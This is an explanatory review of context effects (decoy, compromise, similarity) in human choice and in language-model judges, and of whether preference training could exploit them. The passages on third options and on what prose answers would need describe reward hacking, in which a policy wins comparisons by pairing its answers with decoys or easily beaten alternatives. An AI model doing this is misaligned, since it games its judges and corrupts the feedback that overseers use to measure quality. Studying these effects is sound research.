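# Decoy and compromise effects in judgments of AI outputs, and whether preference optimization can exploit them

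## Context effects, pairwise judgments and preference optimization

A context effect is a change in preference between two options caused by the other options shown. The best-known example is the decoy effect, also called the attraction effect. A shop may sell more of a good phone by placing it beside an overpriced, inferior one that hardly anybody buys. Psychologists and marketing researchers have documented context effects since the 1970s, mainly in people choosing among products or simple shapes.

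Decoy and compromise effects matter for AI because developers train chatbots partly on choices between answers. A judge, who may be a person or a language model, compares answers to the same request and picks the best one. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers like the winners. If an irrelevant third answer can decide which of two good answers wins, a chatbot could in principle win more often without giving better answers.

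### Three effects on one example

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to treat a mild burn. Judges give roughly equal weight to two qualities of the reply, accuracy and brevity. Higher scores are better on both, and neither scale has an upper limit.

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | target |
| B | 5 | 9 | competitor |
| D | 8 | 4 | decoy |
| E | 11 | 3 | extreme |
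| N | 5.2 | 8.8 | near-copy of B |

The choice set is all the options a judge sees when making one judgment. Suppose judges split evenly between A and B when those are the only options.

Another option, D, is worse than A on both qualities but more accurate than B, so only A beats it on both. The attraction effect occurs when judges choose A more often with D present than without it. A is then called the target, B the competitor and D the decoy. Most writers use "attraction" and "asymmetric dominance" interchangeably, but *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, a paper on choice modelling, uses "asymmetric dominance" for this case and "attraction" for a decoy that the target beats on every quality but one.

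Whether D works as a decoy depends on how the judge compares the options. A judge who adds the scores gives A 14, B 14 and D 12, and so finds D worse than both. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025) separates two definitions of a decoy. The first compares options one quality at a time, and D meets it. The second compares whole options in head-to-head choices, where the target should beat the decoy nearly every time but the competitor should beat it only about half the time. For the judge who adds, D fails the second test because A and B beat it by the same margin. Rath and colleagues argue that an option must pass this test for the effect to appear. That is an obstacle to creating decoys among AI answers, which rarely come with two separate scores.

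The compromise effect requires an extreme option. Adding E puts A between E and B on both qualities, and the effect occurs when people choose A more often because it is in the middle. An answer at the opposite end, say (3, 11), would put B in the middle instead, so an experimenter can show three answers throughout and change only the third. *Comparison-Based Choices* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander, 2017) illustrates the pattern with prices. Among options at $10, $15 and $20, people tend to choose the one at $15, but among options at $15, $20 and $25, they lean toward the one at $20. A person with a fixed ranking would prefer the same one of the $15 and $20 options in both sets.

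N produces the similarity effect, in which a new option takes choices mainly from the option it resembles. Judges who want a short answer now split between B and N, while those who want accuracy still pick A. A is therefore chosen more often than B, even though no judge has changed their mind about either. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) describes a similar early explanation, in which a person considers one quality at a time and discards every option that falls short on it. Similar options are kept or discarded together, so they split the choices they receive.

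The direction of a shift in choices can distinguish attraction from similarity. Because D is close to A, a pure similarity effect would have D take choices from A, while an attraction effect would send choices to A. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) used this difference to test a commercial decision model on a labelling task. Adding a label that resembled the wrong answer drew probability away from the wrong answer, as similarity predicts, and the test rejected an attraction effect.

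### Independence and regularity

Choice theorists describe a judge who is free of context effects with two conditions. Write P(A | S) for the probability that the judge picks A from the choice set S. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, holds if for any two sets S and T that both contain A and B

P(A | S) / P(B | S) = P(A | T) / P(B | T).

Other options may take choices from A and B, but only in proportion. Regularity asks for less. If T contains everything in S and something more, then

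P(A | T) ≤ P(A | S),

so an added option never raises the share of an option already there.

Breaking regularity always breaks IIA. Suppose IIA holds and a new option takes a share d of all choices. The old options keep their proportions and together have 1 − d left, so each old share shrinks by the factor 1 − d. None can grow. If one does grow, the proportions must have changed. The reverse does not follow, as invented figures for the burn example make plain:

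| Choice set | A | B | Third option | A : B | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 50% | 50% | – | 1.00 | – | – |
| A third option draws in proportion | 45% | 45% | 10% | 1.00 | holds | holds |
| N splits B's supporters | 50% | 25% | 25% | 2.00 | broken | holds |
| D lifts A | 57% | 40% | 3% | 1.43 | broken | broken |

A crowd of judges, each with a fixed ranking of all the answers, can violate IIA, as the row with N shows, but not regularity, since anybody who picks A from the larger set would also pick it from the smaller one. A violation of IIA may therefore reflect only varied tastes, whereas a violation of regularity means that at least some judges do not choose from a stable ranking. According to Rath and colleagues, after the similarity effect discredited IIA, regularity was the only condition of rational choice that no data had contradicted until the first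 decoy experiments in 1982. Many later studies report only the ratio of A to B, and a rise in that ratio shows a context effect but not whether regularity was violated.

A judge who always favours the longer answer is biased, but that bias can stay the same across choice sets, so it need not be a context effect. Careless judging is harder to distinguish from one. Suppose a judge prefers A to B four to one but answers at random one time in ten. When A and B are the only options, this judge picks A 77% of the time and B 23%, a ratio of 3.35. If a third answer is added that the judge would never pick on purpose, the random picks are spread over three answers instead of two, and the ratio rises to 3.53. Experimenters have to rule out this effect of random answering before concluding that the third answer influenced the judge's preferences.

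### From judgments to a trained model

Preference optimization trains a language model to give answers that judges prefer more often. The model being trained is called the policy because it assigns probabilities to the possible answers to each prompt. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the field's original method in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the policy so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

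Preferences usually come from pairwise judgments, in which a judge compares two answers. A judge can also compare three or more answers at once (a group judgment) or score one answer alone (a single-answer judgment). The judge may be a paid worker with written instructions, a user who has just received two replies, or another language model. In a typical prompt, a model judge receives the user's question and both answers, with instructions to give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie.

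To turn verdicts into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each answer gets a number r, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. The reward model is itself a language model, altered to read a prompt with one answer and return a single number. For each pair in the data its training loss is

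loss = −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer).

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected answer and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so lowering the average loss moves the scores toward the order the judges gave.

In the last step, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Unchecked, these updates can move the policy far from sensible text, so the objective includes a penalty. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) define the objective in *RLHF and IIA* as average reward minus β times the distance between the policy's distribution and that of the model it started from. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry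 assumption, according to the overview of these methods in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026).

Under that assumption, context can't affect an answer's score. The reward model scores each answer from the prompt and that answer alone, so A gets the same score whether it appears with B, with D or by itself. To extend the formula to three or more answers, we divide e^r(A) by the sum of e^r over all the answers in the set. In the ratio of A's probability to B's, that sum cancels and leaves e^(r(A) − r(B)). The ratio therefore doesn't depend on the other answers, which is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) describes Bradley-Terry as the two-option case of the logit model, the standard choice model built on IIA.

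For contrast, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, write down a score that does depend on the choice set:

u(A | S) = v(A) + contributions from each other option in S + contributions from each pair of other options + …

In the burn example, a decoy effect is a positive contribution from D to A's score, and a similarity effect is a negative contribution from N to B's score. The compromise effect is one level higher because it is a positive contribution to A's score from B and E jointly, and it appears only when both are present. An ordinary reward model keeps v(A) and sets all the terms after it to zero.

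Context can still affect training. Suppose judges who also saw D chose A over B by 57 to 40. If the records keep only which of A and B was chosen, the best-fitting scores put A about 0.35 points above B. Without D, the gap would have been zero. The reward model therefore attributes the decoy's effect to A's quality, and the policy update will keep rewarding answers like A even when no decoy is present.

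### Where a third option could come from

A classical decoy is a third option, so the most common form of training, which uses pairwise judgments, appears to be protected from it. Xu and colleagues criticize the assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), arguing that human choices among texts cannot satisfy it because virtually any text has a near-equivalent. They concede that the flaw is "not pronounced" when developers fit a reward model to pairs and then tune the policy to it, but argue that it becomes serious when the format of the question changes.

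Pairwise data also cannot reveal the problem. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that correlations between options cannot be recovered from comparisons of two options at a time, but can be recovered from choices of the best of three. In the simplest case, which the burn example contains, judges split evenly on A against B, A against N and B against N. These results are equally consistent with each answer getting a third of the choices when all three are shown together, and with A keeping half because N is effectively a duplicate of B.

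Two-answer votes can test a weaker assumption of Bradley-Terry, that A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous answers. The assumption fails for closely related models. The larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their decisive direct contests, while their records against shared opponents implied 60.3%. One score per model is therefore too simple even for pairs, but the result is not evidence of a decoy effect because users did not see a third answer.

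To test IIA itself, Bakshi and colleagues needed more than two answers, so they had four model judges choose among three. The third was either a close relative of one of the others or an unrelated answer of similar strength. Using an equally strong answer for comparison guards against the careless judging described earlier. The close relative raised by about 10% the odds that judges would pick the answer unrelated to it over the one related to it, a similarity effect. Much of this effect may come from pooling many prompts, since related models tend to do well and badly on the same ones. Within single prompts, the average effect was only about 3%, with an interval that included zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect.

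A third option can affect a judgment between two answers in four ways. The simplest is that the judge sees several answers at once. Lambert reports that workers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt to produce data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. The developers then split each ranking into all its pairs, six for four answers and thirty-six for nine. The reward model was therefore trained on pairs, although the person who ranked the answers had seen the others too.

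Other items in the same prompt or session are a less visible source of context. A worker may judge hundreds of pairs in a row, and a model judge may receive a batch of unrelated cases in one prompt. Lambert says that reward models ignore shifts in preference over long labelling sessions. There is also evidence that unrelated numbers people have recently seen affect their choices. Noguchi and Stewart describe an experiment in which shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between a likely prize of £0.50 and an unlikely one of £1.50. Shoppers were more likely to gamble on the larger prize when more of the prices on their receipts fell between those two amounts.

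Some evaluations never compare A with B directly. They compare every new answer with the same reference answer and rank systems by how often they beat it. If the Bradley-Terry model held, the choice of reference could not change the order. But suppose the reference is D, and D fits the head-to-head definition of a decoy, with A beating it 95% of the time and B beating it 50% of the time. A then ranks far ahead of B, although judges who saw the two side by side would split evenly. This is not a decoy effect in the strict sense, because D changes the conclusion drawn from separate comparisons, not the preference between A and B. A simple model that Rath and colleagues use to explain the attraction effect works in much the same way. It gives each option a point for every pairwise win, so A scores one for beating D, and B, which only ties, scores none.

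Lastly, a single answer can contain the alternatives. A chatbot that recommends one treatment for the burn may also list two others and explain why they are worse. The judge can see those treatments but cannot vote for them separately. The nearest parallel in the human literature is the "phantom" decoy, which *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* defines as an option that people can see but cannot choose. The parallel is loose because adding a list changes the answer itself, and a fair account of the alternatives may be just what the user needs. But this is the only route where the policy writes the third option and the favoured option together, without needing a particular judging format.

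Control over the third option matters because a policy can exploit a context effect only if its own output affects which options appear together. A context effect that arises by accident only adds noise or bias to the scores. The policy can have this influence inside one answer or in self-play preference optimization, where judges compare its answers with others from the same policy or its earlier versions.

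The first question is whether the people and models who judge AI outputs show attraction, compromise or similarity effects when A and B stay fixed and only the other options shown with them change. The second is whether training can exploit such effects, so that a policy wins more often through reward hacking, which means raising the judge's score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Answering the second question directly would require a training run in which the policy gains wins while a decoy is present and loses them once judges see its answers without one.

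## Decoy and compromise effects in shoppers and in perception tests

Most evidence on context effects comes from people choosing between products described by two numbers. In the first decoy experiments, reported in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982), 153 business students chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. In the beer problem, the target cost 80 cents less per six-pack than the competitor, which scored 20 points higher on quality. One decoy scored 10 points below the target on quality and was no cheaper. Experimenters usually count such an option as a decoy even if it ties with the target on one of the two attributes.

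Two weeks later, 93 of the students made the same choices with the decoys removed. They switched between target and competitor 109 times, and in 63% of those cases they had picked the target when the decoy was there. The target's share was 53% without a decoy and 56% with one. The students chose the decoy only 2% of the time. Even if the 56% excludes those choices, the target still had about 55% of all choices, which is more than 53%, so the result violated regularity. Huber and colleagues attributed the small shift to students repeating their earlier answers, and found a much stronger effect when they compared separate groups. One car, for example, drew 44% of choices without a decoy and 66% with one, though that is only one product and one decoy position out of many.

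Itamar Simonson reported the compromise effect in consumer choices in 1989. Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, later measured attraction and compromise in the same people, with bonuses for consistent answers. Participants estimated the monthly rent of houses from photographs and then ranced three houses at a time by value for money. Each set had a cheap, modest house and an expensive, better one, and the researchers varied the third across a grid of ten levels of quality and ten of price. Among the 189 people in the analysis, attraction and compromise decoys each shifted preferences by about 3 to 5%, and the average similarity effect was indistinguishable from zero. Only 22% of participants showed all three effects in the textbook direction, so an average shift is a poor guide to how any one person judges.

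Context effects also occur when people judge other people. *Social Decoys* reports seven hiring experiments with 6,312 participants, in which one candidate was warm but less competent and another was competent but less warm, with hearts and stars showing the amount of each trait. Adding a third candidate with more extreme traits raised the relative preference for the candidate who then fell in the middle. Adding a clearly inferior candidate often did the same for the candidate it resembled. Both effects held mainly for candidates who defied a gender stereotype, such as a warm but less competent man. In the first experiment, participants rated each candidate on a seven-point scale instead of choosing one, so context can affect scores as well as choices.

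All these tasks depend partly on taste, which people might not have settled before they see the options. Perceptual tests remove that uncertainty because the question of which shape is larger has a correct answer. In 2013, Trueblood and colleagues reported attraction effects in judgments of size. Rath and colleagues explain that this result suggested the effect was not limited to shopping and that the brain represents even physical magnitudes relative to what else is present.

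### The replication dispute

In 2014, two teams (Frederick, Lee and Baskin; Yang and Lynn) reported extensive attempts to replicate the decoy effect. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, report that the teams found it only in stylized laboratory tasks that gave the qualities as numbers. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, summarize Frederick's team as finding that the effect often disappeared when people saw pictures, tasted drinks or had no numerical information. When the qualities are in two columns of numbers, a reader can compare them row by row and see at once that the decoy is worse than the target. This is a serious objection because few real choices come in that form. If the effect depends on the format, it may have little bearing on how people choose.

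In later perceptual tests, published in 2018 and 2022, Spektor and colleagues arranged three shapes in a triangle instead of a row and found that the decoy reduced choices of the target rather than increasing them. In 2021, Trendl and colleagues tested films, which people know from experience and not from a list of scores, and found an effect very close to zero.

Huber, Payne and Puto had replied to the first critics in 2014. Rath and colleagues list four circumstances that, according to the reply, weaken or remove the effect:

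- People already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor, which leaves few choices for a decoy to change.
- They have difficulty seeing that the decoy is worse than the target.
- They differ in how much weight they give to the two qualities.
- They strongly like or dislike the decoy itself.

These conditions are reasonable, and they explain why a picture of a hotel room might work less well than a quality score of 6.5. But if researchers look for a violated condition only after an experiment has failed, no failure can count against the effect. The film study is the hardest result for the reply to explain because, in Rath and colleagues' account, it met all four conditions and still found no effect.

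Rath and colleagues add the head-to-head test described earlier, which researchers can run in advance. Rectangles often fail it because the competitor beats the decoy about as easily as the target does. Suppose participants must pick the largest shape, and the target is 10 wide and 5 high while the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high. A rectangle 10 wide and 4 high qualifies as a decoy by its dimensions, because it is as wide as the target but shorter, and wider than the competitor. But a participant who judges area will find it smaller than both by the same amount, since its area is 40 and each of theirs is 50.

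In their first experiment, 67 students compared such shapes two at a time. The target beat the decoy only slightly more reliably than the competitor did when the shapes were rectangles, but much more reliably when they were specially designed stars. The researchers then showed three shapes together in the triangular layout that had produced Spektor's reversals. Stars produced a normal attraction effect. Rectangles produced no effect on average, and neither did bar-shaped stimuli in reanalysed data from an earlier experiment. A fourth experiment again linked the difference between row and triangular layouts to how clearly the target beat the decoy. It also found that the layout changed the effect of one pair being easier to compare than another.

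The star result is good evidence that clear dominance matters, because the researchers measured dominance in pairs of options before testing for the effect in sets of three. Unclear dominance explains a missing effect better than a reversed one. Rath and colleagues did not reproduce the reversal with rectangles, so their results do not show why Spektor's participants avoided the target.

### Wine purchases and rescue plans

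If the effect needs clear dominance, it should be weak in an ordinary shop, where shelves are crowded and quality is hard to see. Devine and colleagues tested this with 3.6 million wine purchases that about 755,000 loyalty-card holders made at a British grocery chain between August and October 2019. The two attributes they used were the price paid and the average star rating on Vivino, a site where drinkers rate wines. To infer what each shopper could have bought, they grouped all the wines sold in the same shop on the same day and kept only groups of 5 to 20 wines.

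They then picked 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other better rated, and neither made up more than about three quarters of the pair's sales. For each set, they checked whether one wine of the pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the remaining wines. When it was, shoppers were roughly 1% more likely to choose it over its rival. The size of this shift depended on the shopper's purchase history.

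This is the best evidence that something like a decoy effect occurs outside the laboratory, but it is indirect. The researchers did not decide which wines stood on which shelves, so differences between shops or their customers could contribute to the shift. The "decoy" was an average of many wines, none of which had to be worse than the target on both counts. And because the analysis used only purchases of the two wines in each pair, it shows that their ratio changed, not that regularity was violated. Still, the 1% figure suggests that, outside simple two-number tables, the effect may be much smaller than the 22-point jump for a car in 1982.

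Hao and Lewis studied moral choices described in words, which is closer to judging text. They began with gambles that the psychologist Douglas Wedell had used in 1991. One problem offered a 40% chance of $25, a 40% chance of $22 or a 30% chance of $33. The second gamble is a decoy for the first, and a matching problem replaced the second gamble with a decoy for the third. Each participant saw both versions, always with three options, which avoids the distortion from careless answering described earlier. In Wedell's data, people switched to the gamble favored by the decoy in about 15 to 20% of such pairs, and mostly chose consistently.

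Hao and Lewis repeated the gambles with 150 students and then presented the same probabilities and values as rescue plans after a natural disaster. The pattern of choices was nearly identical. Two further experiments used dilemmas in which the interests of different people or groups conflicted, and many of these described at least some features without numbers. The attraction effect appeared there too, though its strength varied across dilemmas.

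Part of that variation came from disagreement about the features. Everybody agrees that a 40% chance of rescue is better than a 30% chance, but people do not always agree on which of two groups has the stronger claim to help, so an option that is plainly inferior in one person's ranking may be the best available in another's. Hao and Lewis modelled each participant's ranking of the features and found that it explained some of the differences in the effect. Their results weaken the claim that decoys need numbers, because a decoy can work in words if the reader ranks the features as the experimenter expects. But the dilemmas were short, and the researchers built each one around two features with three distinct levels, a structure that an ordinary paragraph of advice lacks.

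### Why an inferior option can help another

One explanation starts from how hard it is to compare two options. If one phone plan is cheaper in every respect, anyone can see that it is better. If it has a lower monthly fee but charges more for data, the customer has to work out which difference matters more, and may get it wrong. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, turn this idea into a formula. Let each option x have qualities x₁, x₂ and so on, with weights β₁, β₂ and so on, and let its value be the weighted sum

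U(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The ease of comparing x with y is then an increasing function of the ratio

|U(x) − U(y)| / d(x, y), where d(x, y) = |β₁(x₁ − y₁)| + |β₂(x₂ − y₂)| + …

The numerator is the difference in total value, after advantages and disadvantages have cancelled out. The denominator is the sum of the sizes of the individual differences, so nothing cancels. If x is better on every quality, the two are equal and the ratio is 1, its maximum. The more the advantages and disadvantages offset each other, the closer the ratio comes to 0.

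To turn the ratio r into a probability of choosing the better option, Shubatt and Yang use

P(better option wins) = (1 − κ) − (0.5 − κ)(1 − r)^γ.

Here κ is the error rate when one option is better on every attribute, and γ controls how quickly errors increase as trade-offs appear. Fitting this version to choices between phone plans gave κ = 0.09 and γ = 2.36.

For the burn-treatment answers A (9 for accuracy, 5 for brevity), B (5 and 9) and the decoy D (8 and 4), equal weights and the phone-plan values give these illustrative win rates:

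| Comparison | Accuracy difference | Brevity difference | Lead in value | Distance d | Ratio | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 91% |
| B over D | −3 | +5 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 70% |
| A over B | +4 | −4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 50% |

A and B are better than D by the same amount, but A beats D far more often than B does, because a judge can see that A is better without weighing accuracy against brevity. The formula therefore predicts a distortion even when judges see only two answers at a time, and it gives a reason why comparing every answer with a fixed reference can misrank them. A system optimized for high win rates could exploit this by producing answers that are easy to recognize as better.

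Shubatt and Yang model choices between two options as noisy but unbiased. A trade-off between the options makes people choose the better one less often, but they still choose it more than half the time. In this model, context can reverse a preference only when a third option is present.

That happens because a judge who can't compare A with B directly will use whatever other information is available. Suppose the judge can see that A beats D but has no idea how B compares with either. Before looking, the judge thinks each answer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the expected value of each is 0.5. Learning that A beats D raises A's expected value to 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws. B stays at 0.5, so the judge picks A.

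Shubatt and Yang prove a general version. Suppose A and B are both better than D, and A is easier to compare with D than B is. If A and B are hard enough to compare with each other, a judge who sees D will choose A over B more than half the time, even if B is better. They state the result for a D that the judge can see but not choose, so it also applies to a chatbot's answer that lists rejected alternatives, but only if the judge treats those alternatives as evidence about the recommended one.

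Experiments strongly support the part of the model about choices between two options. Participants chose between two phone plans with two to four kinds of cost for a customer whose data use was known, so every problem had a correct answer. Across 662 problems, a straight line fitted to the results gives an error rate of about 32% when the ratio is near 0 and 6% when it is 1. This relationship was unchanged after adjusting for how much money was at stake between the two plans. When participants faced the same problem twice, they contradicted themselves about 5% of the time if one plan was close to being better on every cost, and more than four times as often in the hardest problems. Shubatt and Yang derive the decoy effect from the model and cite earlier findings, including those of 1982, as consistent with it, but they did not run a new three-option decoy experiment.

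A rival account, adaptive gain, does not require anybody to notice that the decoy is inferior. Dumbalska and colleagues propose that people perceive each quality relative to the average of the options on display. For quality i of answer A, the perceived value is

uᵢ(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−((Aᵢ − meanᵢ − cᵢ)/s)),

where meanᵢ is the average of that quality over all the options, cᵢ moves the midpoint of the curve and s sets how gradual it is. The curve is S-shaped, steep near the average and flat far from it. A weighted average of the perceived qualities then gives the option's overall appeal.

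In the burn example, the weights are equal, each cᵢ is 0 and s is 1. Without D, the average is 7 on both qualities, and A and B each have an appeal of 0.50. Adding D raises the average accuracy to 7.3 and lowers the average brevity to 6. A's brevity score of 5 is now one point below average instead of two. The curve is steep there, so the score looks much better. B's brevity score of 9 was already well above average, where the curve is flatter, so it gains less. A's appeal rises to about 0.56 and B's to 0.52.

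This formula reproduced the full pattern of choices over the grid of third houses when its free parameters were fitted to each participant. One underlying factor accounted for about 95% of the variation in that pattern, which suggests that attraction and compromise have a common cause. But two other formulas that also measure values relative to the alternatives fitted the data equally well, so the experiment supports relative perception in general more than this particular S-shaped curve.

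The accounts differ on choices between two options. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* gives the adaptive-gain formula for any number of options, and with two, the average is the midpoint between them. Suppose one answer is five points better on accuracy but two points worse on both brevity and tone, making it one point better overall. With equal weights and the same settings as before, the flattened curve discounts the five-point advantage more than the two-point ones, so the worse answer scores higher. In Shubatt and Yang's model, the better answer would still be chosen slightly more than half the time. Adaptive gain therefore allows a systematic preference for the worse of two answers even when there is no third answer.

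A study by Rath, Srivastava and Srinivasan, *A Self-directed Expanded Judgment Paradigm*, offers some evidence for deciding between the two accounts. They blurred three options on a screen and let participants reveal only two at a time. Participants picked the better option on each viewing, then made a final choice. In the first experiment, which used 40 people and ordinary consumer goods, the target took 54.6% of the choices between target and competitor, which is a normal attraction effect.

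In a second experiment, 20 people judged the total length of pairs of bars, and on each trial the researchers disabled one of the three comparisons. They then showed each option alone long enough to equalize the total viewing time.

| Disabled comparison | Target's share against the competitor |
|---|---|
| Competitor with decoy | 57.2% |
| Target with decoy | 42.0% |
| Competitor with target | 52.0% |

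When participants could not compare the target with the decoy, they could still see that the competitor beat the decoy, and they chose the competitor more often. Shubatt and Yang's account predicts this, because the competitor was now the option that participants could see beating another. Adaptive gain in its basic form does not predict it, because the same three options were present throughout and their averages never changed. However, the sample was small, the researchers treated the full reversal as an exploratory finding, and the task forced people to compare options in pairs. The experiment therefore shows that these comparisons can produce the effect, but not that people make them when the task doesn't require it.

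### What prose answers would need

Chatbot answers easily meet one of Huber and colleagues' conditions, because two answers from the same chatbot are often about equally good, so a third could change which one is chosen. Dominance is much harder to achieve, because answers differ in accuracy, completeness, tone and length, among other things, and a weaker answer is rarely weaker in every way. Suppose A is one point better than another answer on seven qualities and one point worse on three. Its lead is 4 and the distance is 10, so the ratio is 0.4, and the formula fitted to phone plans predicts that A wins 79% of the time instead of 91%. A bad answer is therefore unlikely to be an effective decoy, because it usually does some things well and may look no worse beside A than beside B.

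A damaged copy of A is a better decoy. If D repeats A but leaves out a step or adds a pointless paragraph, the two differ in only one respect and the judge can see which is better. B, written quite differently, is still hard to compare with either. But the judge has to notice the damage. A nurse would notice a wrong instruction for treating a burn, so D could help A with expert judges. A reader without medical knowledge might think the two versions equally good. For that reader D is a near-copy, and it would take choices from A, as the similarity effect predicts.

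Judges must also agree on what counts as better. An expanded version of A could be an improvement for readers who welcome a longer explanation but a decoy for those who find it tiresome. Averaging over both groups would weaken the effect, as in the moral dilemmas. Written instructions about which qualities matter could strengthen it by making judges rank answers alike.

The attraction effect could reverse when options take a long time to read. A shopper can compare three beers on one card, but a judge has to read three long answers one after another and compare the last with a memory of the first. Rath, Srivastava and Srinivasan cite a 2021 experiment in which Evans and colleagues reversed the effect by presenting options one at a time. Judges would be more likely to make clear comparisons if an evaluation placed answers side by side, highlighted their differences or asked for scores on separate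 qualities than if it showed the answers in sequence.

Compromise effects may be easier to produce in prose than decoy effects, because they do not require one answer to be clearly inferior. They only require a scale on which an answer can look extreme, such as length, which readers can see at a glance. If the replies run to two lines, one page and five pages, the one-page reply is the obvious middle choice, even for a reader who has not checked whether it is correct.

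## Language models choosing among job candidates and labels

When job candidates are described by two numbers, a reader can see at a glance that one is worse than another, which is usually not possible with prose answers. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, used such candidates to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old. They prompted the model to act as a fair recruiter and hire a nurse, and stated that clinical decision-making and patient care were equally important skills. The target candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while the competitor had six and three. The treatment condition added a decoy with two years and five, a year less than the target on both skills but two years more than the competitor in patient care.

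The researchers used the same numbers for a full-stack developer, a welder and a house cleaner. For a mechanical engineer and a social psychologist, one qualification was a degree. The target had a PhD and three years of experience, the competitor had a bachelor's degree and six years, and the decoy had a master's degree and two years.

Models often favour a particular list position or letter, so Valkanova and Yordanov tested the three candidates in all six orders and averaged the results. For GPT-3.5, they read the probability of each letter from the model's output. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so they asked it 100 times per order, which gave 600 answers for each job.

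The effect was measured as the target's share of choices with the decoy present minus its share without, so a positive score violates regularity. Neither random answering nor a fixed preference for one list position can produce a positive score, because averaged over all orders, either would give the target half the choices in a set of two and a third in a set of three.

The score was positive for all six jobs with GPT-3.5. With GPT-4 it was positive and statistically significant for all except the mechanical engineer, and on average it was larger than with GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 was erratic in individual orderings, often choosing one candidate nearly every time even though the two were designed to be equal. When the nurse prompt listed the competitor before the target, GPT-4 almost never chose the target, but it almost always did once the decoy was placed above them both. That change is much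 larger than any in the human experiments, which suggests that part of the effect comes from the decoy disrupting a preference for a position.

### Moving the decoy

Valkanova and Yordanov next gave the third candidate every possible combination of qualifications. When the third candidate was worse than only the target on both qualifications, the models chose the target more often, and the same held for the competitor. A third candidate who was worse than both made little difference. This is the study's best evidence that the models respond to dominance and not just to the presence of a third candidate.

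The most effective decoy depended on the type of qualification. When both qualifications were years of experience, the effect was strongest for decoys that were strictly worse than the target on each. When one was a degree, the effect was strongest for decoys with the same degree as the target. Using such a decoy produced an effect when GPT-4 was choosing a mechanical engineer, where the first experiment had found none. Phantom decoys, candidates who were better than the target but could not be hired because they had no work permit, also helped the target, but less consistently.

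With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target more when the two candidates had the same gender, even though gender was irrelevant to the choice. The researchers signalled gender by writing "his" or "her" instead of "their". GPT-4 showed no significant difference on average. The GPT-3.5 result fits the earlier argument that a damaged copy of an AI answer would make a good decoy.

The map also shows signs of a compromise effect in GPT-4, and weaker ones in GPT-3.5. The target has three years of one skill and six of the other. GPT-4 chose the target more often when the third candidate had one year and eight, which is not worse but makes the target the middle option between two extremes. The target's share fell sharply when the third candidate was the most balanced of the three. This drop is weaker evidence, because some balanced candidates are better. Someone with five years of each skill has ten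 in total, while the target and the competitor each have nine.

Warning the models about the decoy effect did not significantly change the average bias in either one. The warning explained the effect, gave an example, and advised the model to compare candidates in pairs and ignore any who were worse than another on every qualification. In GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist but slightly increased it for other jobs. With only six jobs, the test could have missed a moderate benefit. The models also had to reply with a single letter, which left them no room to work through the recommended comparisons. A model that reasons in writing before it answers might make better use of the advice.

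Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit the decoy effect by submitting two CVs, one real and one fake and slightly worse. This works only if both CVs appear in the same comparison. A chatbot in training would likewise need both of its responses to appear in the same comparison.

### Does training create the effect?

Valkanova and Yordanov tested models that had already had preference training. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses. The models chose among frying pans, phones, cars and properties, each described by a price and a quality rating. The score is again the target's share with a decoy minus its share without one, calculated separately for targets that cost more than the competitor and targets that cost less.

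| Model before and after tuning | Dearer target | Cheaper target |
|---|---|---|
| T5 → Flan-T5 | 0.02 → −0.18 | −0.15 → 0.20 |
| Mistral → Mistral-Instruct | 0.03 → 0.24 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| DaVinci → DaVinci-003 | −0.15 → −0.02 | −0.17 → 0.08 |

The table only partly supports Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion that tuning introduces or amplifies the decoy effect. Flan-T5 gained the effect for cheaper targets but moved in the opposite direction for more expensive ones, and Mistral changed significantly only for more expensive ones. The third row compares two OpenAI models that may differ in more than tuning.

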